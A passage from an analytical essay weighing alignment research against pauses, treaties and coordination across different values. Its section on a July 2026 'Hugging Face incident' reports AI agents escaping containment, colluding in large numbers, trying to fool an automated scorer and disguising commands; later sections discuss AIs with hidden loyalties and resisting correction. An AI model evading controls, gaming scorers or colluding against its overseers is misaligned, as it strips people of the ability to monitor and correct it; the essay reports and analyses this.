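Still, the copying fits Gan's assumption that each competitor sticks to one speed less well than it fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors respond to each other. If AI companies also copy one another, one company's restraint could spread and lower the risk below Gan's 57 per cent, but recklessness could spread just as easily. Funders would then have more reason to support monitoring that shows companies quickly and reliably when a rival is being careful, since a company can't copy restraint it doesn't see.

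## How alignment work and AI agreements could backfire

Most models of racing assume that every company benefits when safety methods improve. In practice, each company decides which methods to use, and it may use them to release a product sooner. Some people therefore argue that alignment research can make a catastrophe more likely. Critics of AI agreements similarly argue that a pause or treaty could make the world more dangerous.

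### Safeguards that only careful companies use

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post from 2026, argues from four premises. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

1. The more capable a company's AI already is, the faster the company can improve it.
2. Careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
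4. Without strong political work, careful companies adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies do.

If all four are true, each new safeguard slows the careful companies but not the reckless ones. The gap then widens, because the leader's better models attract investors and help build the next models. The post argues that research is currently strong and policy weak, and that this is worse than if both were weak. If research were weak too, careful companies would run only the tests they chose and could still compete for the lead. The best case combines strong research with laws that make everyone use the results. The post therefore recommends that funders spend more on lobbying and advocacy, even if they have to take the money from research.

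In a hypothetical example, two companies compete for the lead, and a new safeguard halves the risk from any company that uses it. Whether the research does harm depends on how much ground the careful company loses to the other.

| | Careful company's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if its rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Only the careful company uses it, at a small cost in speed | 45% | 5% | 30% | 18.75% |
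| Only the careful company uses it, at a large cost in speed | 30% | 5% | 30% | 22.5% |
| The law requires it of both | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |

The safeguard raises the overall risk if it lowers the careful company's chance of leading by more than ten points.

The post calls its second premise perhaps the weakest. A reckless company may suffer failures that force it to retrain its models, and business customers may pay more for a supplier that protects their data. But the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. Investors do not seem to have been deterred. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering in history. Investors may have bought the shares because of its models, not its caution.

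Eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. He added that only a law could ensure widespread compliance by companies, which is close to the fourth premise. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The delay is a small test of the argument, which will look stronger if Anthropic falls behind and its rivals adopt none of the new safeguards, and weaker if they copy the safeguards or Anthropic soon catches up.

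*We need a hardware moratorium now* goes further, arguing that even if the leading companies had perfect safety methods, they would gain a few months to a couple of years before openly available models became equally capable. Anyone can run such a model without its maker's safeguards. This objection also applies to laws that bind only the leading companies.

The optional-adoption argument doesn't apply to alignment research that makes safeguards so cheap that even a reckless company would use them. It also doesn't apply to research on verification or on tests that a regulator could require, because both make it easier to impose binding rules on every company.

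### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Andrew Critch's point that companies will fund the alignment work they can sell has a stricter economic version. Companies gain from spending on safety because failures damage their brands and invite lawsuits and regulation. A company keeps spending until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on capability. If a charity does some of the same work for free, the company can move some of its own money from safety to capability.

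Suppose a company wants $100 million of research on keeping its agents within their instructions, and a donor pays for $10 million of it. If the company cuts its own budget by $10 million, the donor has added no safety research and has freed $10 million for the race. If it cuts $7 million, she has added $3 million of research, or 30 per cent of her grant. This loss is in addition to the one in Gan's model, where companies cancel roughly a third of the benefit of better safety research by racing faster.

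The calculation treats all safety research as equally good. A team that wants high scores on a safety test may train a model to look honest, while a team that fears a catastrophe is more likely to check whether the model is honest. Replacing the first team with the second could do a lot of good even if total spending stayed the same. Some companies may also spend more on safety than profit alone would justify.

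To judge whether a grant replaced company money, a donor could look at what happens when the grant ends. It probably did if a company hires the researchers and continues the project, and it did not if the work stops. Commercial interest can also grow, so a project that needed charity in 2024 may not need it now.

Companies have little reason to pay for methods that will matter only for much more capable systems, research on how many AI systems from different makers affect one another, or methods for verifying a treaty. Such results help every developer, so no single company can keep the benefit to itself.

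### Warning signs and the Hugging Face incident

A related argument is that visible AI failures short of catastrophe serve as warning signs. They make people take the risk more seriously, which leads to more safety work. Failures then become rarer, and the worry fades. A donor who pays to prevent ordinary failures may therefore get no more safety in the end, because companies and governments relax, just as a boiler on a thermostat runs less when someone brings an extra heater into the room. She could even do harm by preventing a large failure that would have led to a treaty. The argument stops working once AI systems are able to take over, because people might not get a chance to respond to the next large failure.

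The best test so far is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated without permission. It also reports that they broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data.

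METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, posted over 70,000 messages and files to one another in less than a week, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most were trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge them so they could fool it. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied, an agent disguised a command it was running.

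OpenAI had smaller warnings before the Hugging Face breach. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Because these small failures led to repairs but not to alarm, preventing them would not have deprived the world of much warning.

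The large failure did change behavior. OpenAI paused part of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and alignment. It now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. In September it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. By then 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation and 15 states had told the company to preserve evidence.

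Legislators also moved quickly at first. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Ted Lieu's office's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* mentions a second bill, from six members of the House, that would require independent security audits. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing, which is how this breach began. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which proposals could become law.

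More than four months after the incident, it had led to investigations, draft laws and large changes at one company, but no binding federal limit. Warning signs will look more valuable if the next Congress passes a strong law and its sponsors cite the breach, but a donor should put less weight on them if attention fades.

A rough calculation shows when a serious incident would do more good than harm as a warning. If it has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a law that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, the expected reduction is 0.2 points. The incident then does more harm than good if its chance of becoming the catastrophe itself is above one in 500, even before counting the damage to its victims. Few people would claim to know that the chance is lower than that for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

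Cotra doubts that the next warning will be so clear. The agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have done so, and companies may also cover up future problems. If she is right, research that exposes hidden misbehaviour creates warnings instead of removing them. The investigation was technical work of this kind, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private Senate briefing with one of its researchers.

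The argument is therefore strongest against work that quietly fixes failures customers would have noticed. It does not apply to verification research or long-term work on alignment methods, because neither makes today's failures less visible. It is also a reason for donors to fund draft laws before an incident happens. For example, a better draft of the Kill Switch Act, ready in June, might have covered the breach in July.

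### Faster progress and earlier release

Alignment research could also bring dangerous AI closer. A method that makes a model do what its user wants makes the model more useful, and companies can spend the extra income on building stronger ones. Alignment researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which helped turn language models into popular products. Other methods may need advances in capability to work. For instance, a system that learns people's preferences from examples may need a deep understanding of human psychology. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* mentions that the AI researcher Connor Leahy begged people to stop publishing research on interpretability.

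McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, or about 0.003 points a day. In the earlier invented example, $2 million of alignment research lowered the risk by about the same amount as one of those days. A $2 million project would therefore cancel its own benefit if it brought superintelligence forward by a day. But if companies spent $50 billion a year on making AI more capable, a day of progress would cost them about $140 million. To cancel its benefit, the project would have to speed up AI about 70 times as much per dollar as research designed to do so.

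Most projects probably fall well below that, though a rare breakthrough might not. Donors can check whether companies quickly build a published method into their products and whether the method improves scores on tests of general ability. Work that only detects failures is less likely to speed up progress than work that makes a model more helpful. Researchers can also share a risky result with a few developers instead of publishing it.

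Research may also lead a company into David Krueger's "ditch of danger", where a system is safe enough to sell but still can't be trusted. The problem is worse if the company underestimates how hard alignment is. Suppose a company will accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster. It estimates the risk from its new system at 3 per cent, when the true risk is 10 per cent, so it doesn't release the system. New research then lowers its estimate to 1 per cent and the true risk to 8 per cent. The system is safer, but the company now releases it, so the risk to the public rises from zero to 8 per cent.

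The example changes if a rival would have released an equally dangerous system anyway, because the research then lowers the risk from 10 to 8 per cent. It also changes if failures grow gradually as systems become more capable. The company would then learn from minor accidents that its estimates were too low, and each improvement in safety would reduce the harm. The danger is greatest when systems behave well until they gain some new ability, such as recognising tests, and then suddenly become dangerous.

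The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain its agents and believed it was secure, so it underestimated the risk. But the failure became visible before it was catastrophic, and the company tightened its safeguards. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing, before each release, how often they expect serious misbehaviour, so that outsiders could compare the forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts were usually too low, research that reassures companies would look more dangerous.

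This objection mostly doesn't apply to research that measures risk more accurately, because such research can raise a company's estimate of the risk as well as lower it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. It is doubtful that a research programme is easier to stop than to start, since people whose jobs depend on it will defend it and outsiders may find it hard to judge. This weakens one argument for a cautious donor to keep funding alignment research while she is unsure.

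### Pauses that bind only the careful

Critics of AI agreements also worry about who complies. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argues that a pause is a bad idea even for people whose only concern is catastrophe. He wrote it soon after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. If only the United States pauses, he expects chips, money and talent to move to other countries, perhaps beyond the reach of democratic governments. An international treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development.

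Leicht also thinks politicians would pass the pieces in the wrong order. A domestic moratorium could be ready before an election, while a treaty would take years. The groups that had united over jobs, electricity or dislike of technology companies would accept the moratorium and leave the treaty for later. He thinks a partial pause would be worse than none, even though partial success is progress in most areas of policy.

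Supporters often answer that they want a mutual pause. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody credible was calling for a unilateral one, and that China has more reason to agree now, while it is behind, than it will in two years. But the Sanders bill relied on American export controls instead of a treaty, so Leicht's worry about the order of events is reasonable.

A better reply comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and benefit from leaks. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would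 shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

This supports slowing down much more than it supports stopping. A halt of several years would erase a half-year lead unless China stopped too. The estimate also depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American models, which people could check by watching whether Chinese releases slow down when American ones do. If Chinese companies kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, Leicht's objection would be much stronger. The objection mostly doesn't apply to agreements to share incident reports or open emergency channels, since a country gives up little speed by joining them.

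### Chips and research during a pause

If a pause stops training but not chip production, developers could train a far larger model as soon as it ended. With computing power doubling every year, a three-year pause would allow an eightfold jump, leaving less time to find problems at each stage. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a GPT-4-era essay, warns that such a jump could concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems. AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for a similar build-up of hardware in other technologies and found none. A commenter there pointed out that AI may differ because its progress is limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

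A proposal from October 2026 is meant to avoid the problem by limiting which chips are made. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write it, are interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new leading models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. People could keep using AI, and no stock of new training chips would build up. The proposal relies on the small number of companies that control the supply of advanced chips. Its weak points are that training chips already exist and that engineers might find ways to train on the new ones. If engineers did, that would be strong evidence against the proposal.

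Training methods, like chips, can improve in secret. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) reports a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, who doubts that a ban on training could last more than three or four years. antra argues that the temptation to cheat is larger than in arms control, because a hidden AI is useful every day, while a hidden bomb does little for its owner until others know about it. antra adds that research on better training methods needs less computing power than people assume, and that the threat of regulation would push untracked chips onto the black market. This objection would be much weaker if verification experts could reliably find small hidden projects in trials.

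*AI pause will likely backfire* also raises the earlier worry that a ban on training would keep alignment researchers from the systems they most need to study. At the time, a pause would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models. The objection is weaker now because researchers could still study models that can already deceive their monitors and organise attacks.

### Who gains power, and who makes money

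Somebody has to enforce an agreement, and the enforcer could abuse that power. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A government with such powers could use them against a company it disliked. Leicht thinks the present mix of competing private companies, mostly in democracies, provides checks that a drastic intervention might destroy. He cites the policy writer Dean Ball's view that a unilateral pause would have "unconscionable consequences" for Americans' rights. antra expects that once a pause began, politics would make it almost impossible to lift.

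A race can concentrate power too, since the winner might end up with technology that nobody else could resist. We should therefore compare an enforcer that has legal limits with a winner that has none. Legislators can reduce the danger from an enforcer with court review, an expiry date and auditors from several countries. If legislators kept extending a temporary limit on developers who had met the conditions for lifting it, that would support antra. Agreements about incident reports or human control of nuclear weapons need much weaker enforcement, so they largely avoid this problem.

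Rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* quotes Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld, suggesting that Anthropic may be trying to shape regulation in its own favour. A ban on training stronger models would protect the leading companies directly, because newcomers could not overtake whichever company had the best model when the ban began. The leaders would benefit even if they supported the ban for honest reasons.

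Whether a rule protects established companies from competition depends on how legislators write it. The Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A new competitor would be exempt until it had grown large, so the costs would fall on the established companies. Donors can look at which rules the leading companies support. If they back rules with fixed costs that small rivals can't afford and resist rules whose costs fall on themselves, the suspicion that they want to limit competition is justified. Amodei's November proposals are some evidence against it, since they would let a regulator block the release of Anthropic's own models.

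### Political opposition

Demands for a pause could make milder safety laws harder to pass. Leicht observed that ideas shared by the populist left and right, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have rarely become law in the United States. Radical demands can help moderate ones when moderates share the same goal, but he saw no sign of this. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours of its introduction. He feared that condemning a pause would become an easy way for politicians to show they were not against growth or technology.

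An AI pause that lowered share prices could also turn millions of savers against AI regulation in general. Roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Leicht wrote before the Hugging Face incident, and the politics have changed since. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. There are now moderate bills on audits and incident reports, as well as Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence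 permanently. Still, President Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back, and the incident may have changed the mood more than campaigners did.

The next Congress should provide better evidence. If legislators who vote for audits present them as a reasonable alternative to a pause, the campaigners will probably have helped. If legislators instead reject audits as a first step towards a pause, Leicht will have been right.

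Even a successful campaign could produce a bad law. antra puts the chance of good regulation after an incident at 50 per cent at best, with an equal chance of a law that permanently damages the prospects for alignment. At those odds, campaigning is worthwhile only if a good law would remove more risk than a bad one would add. People who already expect a disaster will find that easier to believe than people who think things are going fairly well, and Leicht and antra disagree with pause campaigners largely on this point.

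Leicht's own plan avoids most of the objections to a pause. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, then help build a market for independent assessors, and finally write narrow rules for the problems the assessors found. He thinks this could take months to years. But Cotra wrote in August that within six months AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A donor who shares her view may find the plan sensible but too slow.

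## How the ranking depends on what one values

People who agree on every probability can still rank alignment research and coordination differently, because the two kinds of work prevent different bad outcomes. Suppose a technical project would lower the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and a political project at the same cost would lower the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two points, with a good future replacing the bad one in each case. Someone who only wants to stop AI from taking over should fund the technical project, while someone who thinks the dictatorship is more than half as bad as the takeover should fund the political one.

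### Preventing extinction or takeover

For people with this aim, alignment research addresses the danger directly, while a treaty or a ceasefire matters only if it makes takeover or extinction less likely. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (longtermists give great weight to the distant future), gives them another reason to worry more about misaligned AI than about people misusing AI. Most human goals are easier to reach with other humans around, but an AI's goals might be incompatible with our survival.

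An AI takeover might not cause extinction, however. In the comments on Hutchinson's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving a takeover until at least 2100 at more than half, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. Present civilisation needs only about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, so people could survive if a few AIs cared about them even slightly. Another commenter finds the arguments that a takeover would probably end in extinction quite compelling.

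If MacAskill is right that only a fifth of AI takeovers would kill everyone, alignment research is worth a fifth as much to someone who cares only about extinction. Peace work loses only about half its value. On the earlier figures, a great-power war adds 3.7 points of existential risk, 2.2 through AI and 1.5 through other dangers. Counting a fifth of the AI part and all of the rest leaves 1.9 points. Peace work is then about 2.6 times as valuable relative to alignment research as it was before, though this somewhat overstates the change, because some of the other catastrophes would leave survivors too.

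Preventing extinction now also matters less if extinction remains likely later. If every later century carried a one in six chance of extinction, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average after being saved today. Institutions that halved the risk in each century would extend that to 11. People who expect the danger to persist therefore have reason to favour institutions that last, while those who expect humanity to become permanently safe, for instance by settling other planets, have more reason to concentrate on the next few decades.

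### Making a surviving future good

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series for the research organisation Forethought, divides the value of the future into two factors:

value = surviving × flourishing.

Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or AI takeover. Flourishing is how good we can expect the future to be if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. In MacAskill's illustration, surviving is 80 per cent and flourishing is 10 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would then add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

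A donor can't solve either problem completely, so it is more useful to compare one-point gains. A one-point gain in survival is worth 0.1 per cent of the best future, and a one-point gain in flourishing is worth 0.8 per cent. Work on flourishing is therefore better value if a one-point gain there costs less than eight times as much as one in survival. MacAskill doesn't claim to know that it does. He regards doubt about whether anyone can improve the distant future as the best argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

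His result also depends on how hard a very good future is to reach. If survivors could expect 90 per cent of the best feasible future, removing all threats to survival would add 18 per cent and perfecting the future only 8. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think a very good future is hard to reach because a civilisation could go wrong in many separate ways, such as mistreating digital minds or dividing up the resources of space badly. If the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its average value is one thirty-second, or about 3 per cent.

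Work in either field can affect both survival and flourishing. Suppose an alignment project raises survival by one point, while a coordination project raises it by 0.3 points and flourishing by 0.2, because more people share control of AI. With MacAskill's starting figures, the alignment project adds 0.1 per cent of the value of the best future and the coordination project adds 0.19. The alignment project would lose its gain if it also helped bad rulers enough to lower flourishing from 10 to 9.875 per cent.

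Another reason to discount work on survival is that a world that only just avoids disaster is more likely than most to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worse than average. If the futures that alignment research saves are half as good as other surviving futures, saving them is worth half as much.

### Why attention has moved from extinction

Hutchinson has noticed longtermists turning from extinction towards other dangers, especially extreme concentration of power. She gives three reasons that could justify the change:

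- Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. Models can work out what people want from a short, vague request, and when their goals differ from ours, we can usually understand them. More people also work on the problem, so the next researcher may add less.
- AI has improved quickly enough to outrun governments, but slowly enough for ambitious people to see its value and plan to control it.
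- The American federal government has opposed safety laws and shown less respect for the separation of powers than people expected.

She also suspects people may have changed their minds for weaker reasons. Turmoil on OpenAI's board made the struggle for power vivid, American politics became more divided, and people who want allies may emphasise a danger that the public finds easier to believe. She still thinks it is very hard to affect the distant future predictably except by preventing extinction, but she leans towards giving the other risks somewhat more priority than she used to.

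Her first reason has weakened since she wrote in May 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later had an understandable goal, to fool a scorer, but that did not make them safe. Neglect is a stronger reason for moving money. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote ten to a hundred times as much money and skilled labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentration of power. In a survey he ran at a meeting in February, concentration of power ranked just above misaligned AI as a priority, but only 16 people responded.

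### Whose values an aligned AI serves

A ruler today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that obeys whoever controls it could replace many of them. MacAskill, drawing on a study of AI-enabled coups, warns that AI systems might be loyal, openly or secretly, to a leader instead of an institution, and that a small group might have sole access to AI able to plan a coup.

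He also describes how a dominant power could make its rule permanent. It would train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over military and police machines, and store copies of it in several places. It would use the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. A ruler might escape death by copying his mind into a machine. These plans would fail if the AI pursued goals of its own, so successful alignment without good institutions could entrench a small group for a very long time.

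Some technical work would reduce this danger, such as training AI to refuse illegal orders and testing it for hidden loyalties. MacAskill distinguishes corrigibility, where an AI lets people correct it, from value-alignment, where it aims to do good. A corrigible AI is less likely to take over, but it may obey a dictator. An AI with good values might refuse to help him, but it might also resist correction if its values were slightly wrong. MacAskill wants more work on value-alignment alongside corrigibility, though he expects companies to prefer products whose moral judgements are predictable.

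Political work can spread control more directly. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and let more than one branch of government oversee it. Countries could develop advanced AI together under an agreement that expires. As a precedent, MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project. The terms of any such agreement matter because whoever enforces limits on AI could abuse that power.

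MacAskill mentions an argument against spreading control, which is that a single wise ruler would get everything right, while a group of decision-makers would probably get something wrong. In the model with five factors, the average value rises from about 3 to 17 per cent if all five always go equally well or badly, as they might if one person made every decision. He is cautious about this argument because centralised power has a terrible record, and he expects people who seize it to be crueller than average.

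Developers may also have unusual values. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many people in AI development lean towards maximising total wellbeing and might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Someone who believes this will want the public to have a say in the values that companies align their systems with.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think it is premature to debate whose goals an AI should have. In *Aligned to whom?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the answer makes no difference yet because nobody can give an AI any particular goal. They also think the debate is dangerous because it encourages governments to see superintelligence as a prize and race for it. In their view, a country that builds superintelligence would not own it, and everyone would die. They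 want governments to agree on a worldwide halt first, which people can support whatever their politics or religion.

They have a tentative answer for later, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what all living people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act on what those wishes had in common. But they would not let disagreement about this proposal delay a halt.

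Their argument is convincing if alignment is nearly hopeless. If there is a 2 per cent chance that developers can choose a superintelligence's goals, work on whose goals they choose will matter in only one future in 50, whereas a 50 per cent chance would make it matter in half of all futures. Leaving this work until developers have solved alignment would also be risky, because whoever controlled the first aligned system might have no reason to share power.

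Both sides want coordination, but of different kinds. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to race. Yudkowsky and Soares would worry that such a promise makes superintelligence look more worth racing for. A donor who thinks rivals race mainly because they fear domination should favour MacAskill's approach, while one who thinks they race because they overrate what they would win should favour the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

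### Preventing extreme suffering

Some altruists care most about preventing the worst suffering, even in a future where most lives are happy. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which they call "s-risks", are about as likely and as serious as extinction. An indifferent AI might run vast numbers of simulated minds that can suffer, if such minds are possible. Rival AIs might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions, and sometimes carry out the threat.

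Lukas Gloor suggests that this concern changes a person's priorities in practice only if they consider extreme suffering roughly 100 times as important as extreme happiness. MacAskill gives bad things 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones, and still thinks improving good futures is probably a higher priority than preventing s-risks.

For people above Gloor's threshold, alignment could either reduce suffering or increase it. An AI that cared about suffering would avoid creating it, but one with almost the right goals might be worse than one with random goals. Brian Tomasik calls this a "near miss" on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness. In another, which he admits is a toy example, an error reverses the AI's goal, so that it minimises everything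 people value.

According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody does any alignment research, because AI then has nothing to do with human values. The risk is also zero if the research succeeds perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between, so further research could raise or lower it. Suppose a near miss causes 20 times as much suffering as an ordinary takeover and successful alignment causes none. Research that prevents takeovers then reduces suffering only if fewer than one in 20 of the prevented takeovers become near misses instead. Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse on average, since an AI with no human values would have no reason to avoid even the worst forms of agony.

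This leads suffering-focused writers to choose between types of alignment research. Gloor favours methods that let people correct an AI or limit its effects on the world, because they leave time to notice mistakes. He warns against giving early systems a complete set of human values, and so partly disagrees with MacAskill. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends research on avoiding near misses and on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict. Gloor judged alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly positive without such precautions, and strongly positive with them.

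Tomasik was more confident about work to make AI development careful and cooperative. Conflict itself causes suffering, and a race leaves less time to discover whether an AI design could cause suffering. In *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, Tomasik (2015) therefore recommends that people who want to reduce suffering help slow the arms race. He also suggests work to make philosophical thinking more sophisticated, in addition to the tolerance and stronger institutions he had called for in 2013.

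Cooperation also helps people with unusual values find allies. Gloor says people who care only about suffering should never make human extinction more likely, even if they see little point in preventing it, and should look for projects that others also support. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that people with many different values could support work to prevent the worst outcomes. It adds that ruling out some outcomes is easier than achieving one specific outcome.

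An agreement that keeps the peace could still leave a great deal of suffering. Peaceful democracies can cause suffering on a huge scale, as factory farming shows. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that aligning AI with society's present values could make its moral failings permanent, and they want international cooperation based on compassion. Aligning an AI might also involve mistreating it, if it can suffer. For someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering, a treaty that protects digital minds could be worth more than one that only divides power fairly.

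### Protecting people alive now

A person who cares only about people alive today can still have strong reasons to fund alignment research. If an AI takeover has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves 16 million of today's eight billion people on average. Lowering the chance of a war by the same amount would save more lives only if the war would kill over 1.6 billion people, about 24 times as many as the Second World War did.

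In the invented example, $1 million of alignment research lowered the risk by 0.0014 points. That saves about 22,000 lives on average, or one for every $45. If the example is a hundred times too optimistic, the cost is still about $4,500 a life, compared with about $1.3 million for the peacekeeping described earlier. A cheap way to prevent a nuclear war could shrink the gap a good deal.

Delay matters more on this view than on the others. About 60 million people die each year. If aligned superintelligence could prevent a quarter of those deaths, waiting a year for it would mean 15 million more deaths. On McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, the wait would save an expected 16 million lives if a fifth of takeovers killed everyone, and 80 million if all of them did. For someone who cares about the next million years, the lives lost to a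 year's delay are tiny compared with the value of lowering the risk by one point. People with these two aims could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed about the danger.

People with different values are more likely to agree on the value of preventing war. MacAskill points out that a catastrophe that killed billions without causing extinction might also destroy democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

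### A safer technique in the hands of a state at war

Suppose a state at war has kept AI agents out of most military operations because it can't trust them. Researchers then find a technique that keeps agents within their orders, and this state adopts it first. Its agents are less likely to escape control, but it can now use many more of them. If the state wins, its leaders might hold power that nobody can challenge. Its rival might also attack before the advantage becomes decisive.

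| Outcome | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 8% |
| Lasting rule by a small group | 10% | 14% |
| The war grows and kills a billion people | 5% | 9% |
| AI systems carry out threats of mass suffering | 0.10% | 0.15% |

A takeover and lasting rule by a small group exclude each other, while the larger war and the threats could accompany either.

The technique lowers the risk of takeover by two percentage points, so someone who wants to prevent takeover should welcome it. Someone who cares only about extinction should be more careful. If a fifth of takeovers kill everyone, the technique lowers extinction risk from AI by 0.4 points, but it would raise extinction risk from war by the same amount if one in ten of these larger wars ended in extinction.

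If one values the quality of the future, the result depends on how bad rule by the small group would be. The technique makes that outcome four percentage points more likely, and makes takeover and shared power each two points less likely. If a takeover is worth nothing, the technique does harm unless rule by the small group is at least half as good as shared power. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the first row instead, because they don't expect a technique that works on today's agents to control a superintelligence.

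A suffering-focused donor would compare the two-point drop in the risk of takeover with the 0.05-point rise in the risk that AI systems carry out their threats. Leaving aside any suffering under the small group, the technique increases total suffering if carrying out those threats causes more than 40 times as much suffering as an ordinary takeover. The donor might prefer a version of the technique that also stops agents from making threats.

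If a fifth of takeovers kill everyone, the technique saves an average of 32 million lives among people alive now by preventing takeovers, but it causes 40 million deaths through the larger war. For these people, it does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of takeovers kill everyone.

Now suppose negotiators arrange a ceasefire and both states adopt the technique together. If this keeps the last three risks at their original levels and takeover still falls to 8 per cent, the technique is good for all four aims. The negotiators have added nothing for a donor who cares only about takeover, but for a donor who cares about people alive now, they have saved 40 million lives on average, more than the 32 million saved by the technique.

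## Comparing projects across possible worlds

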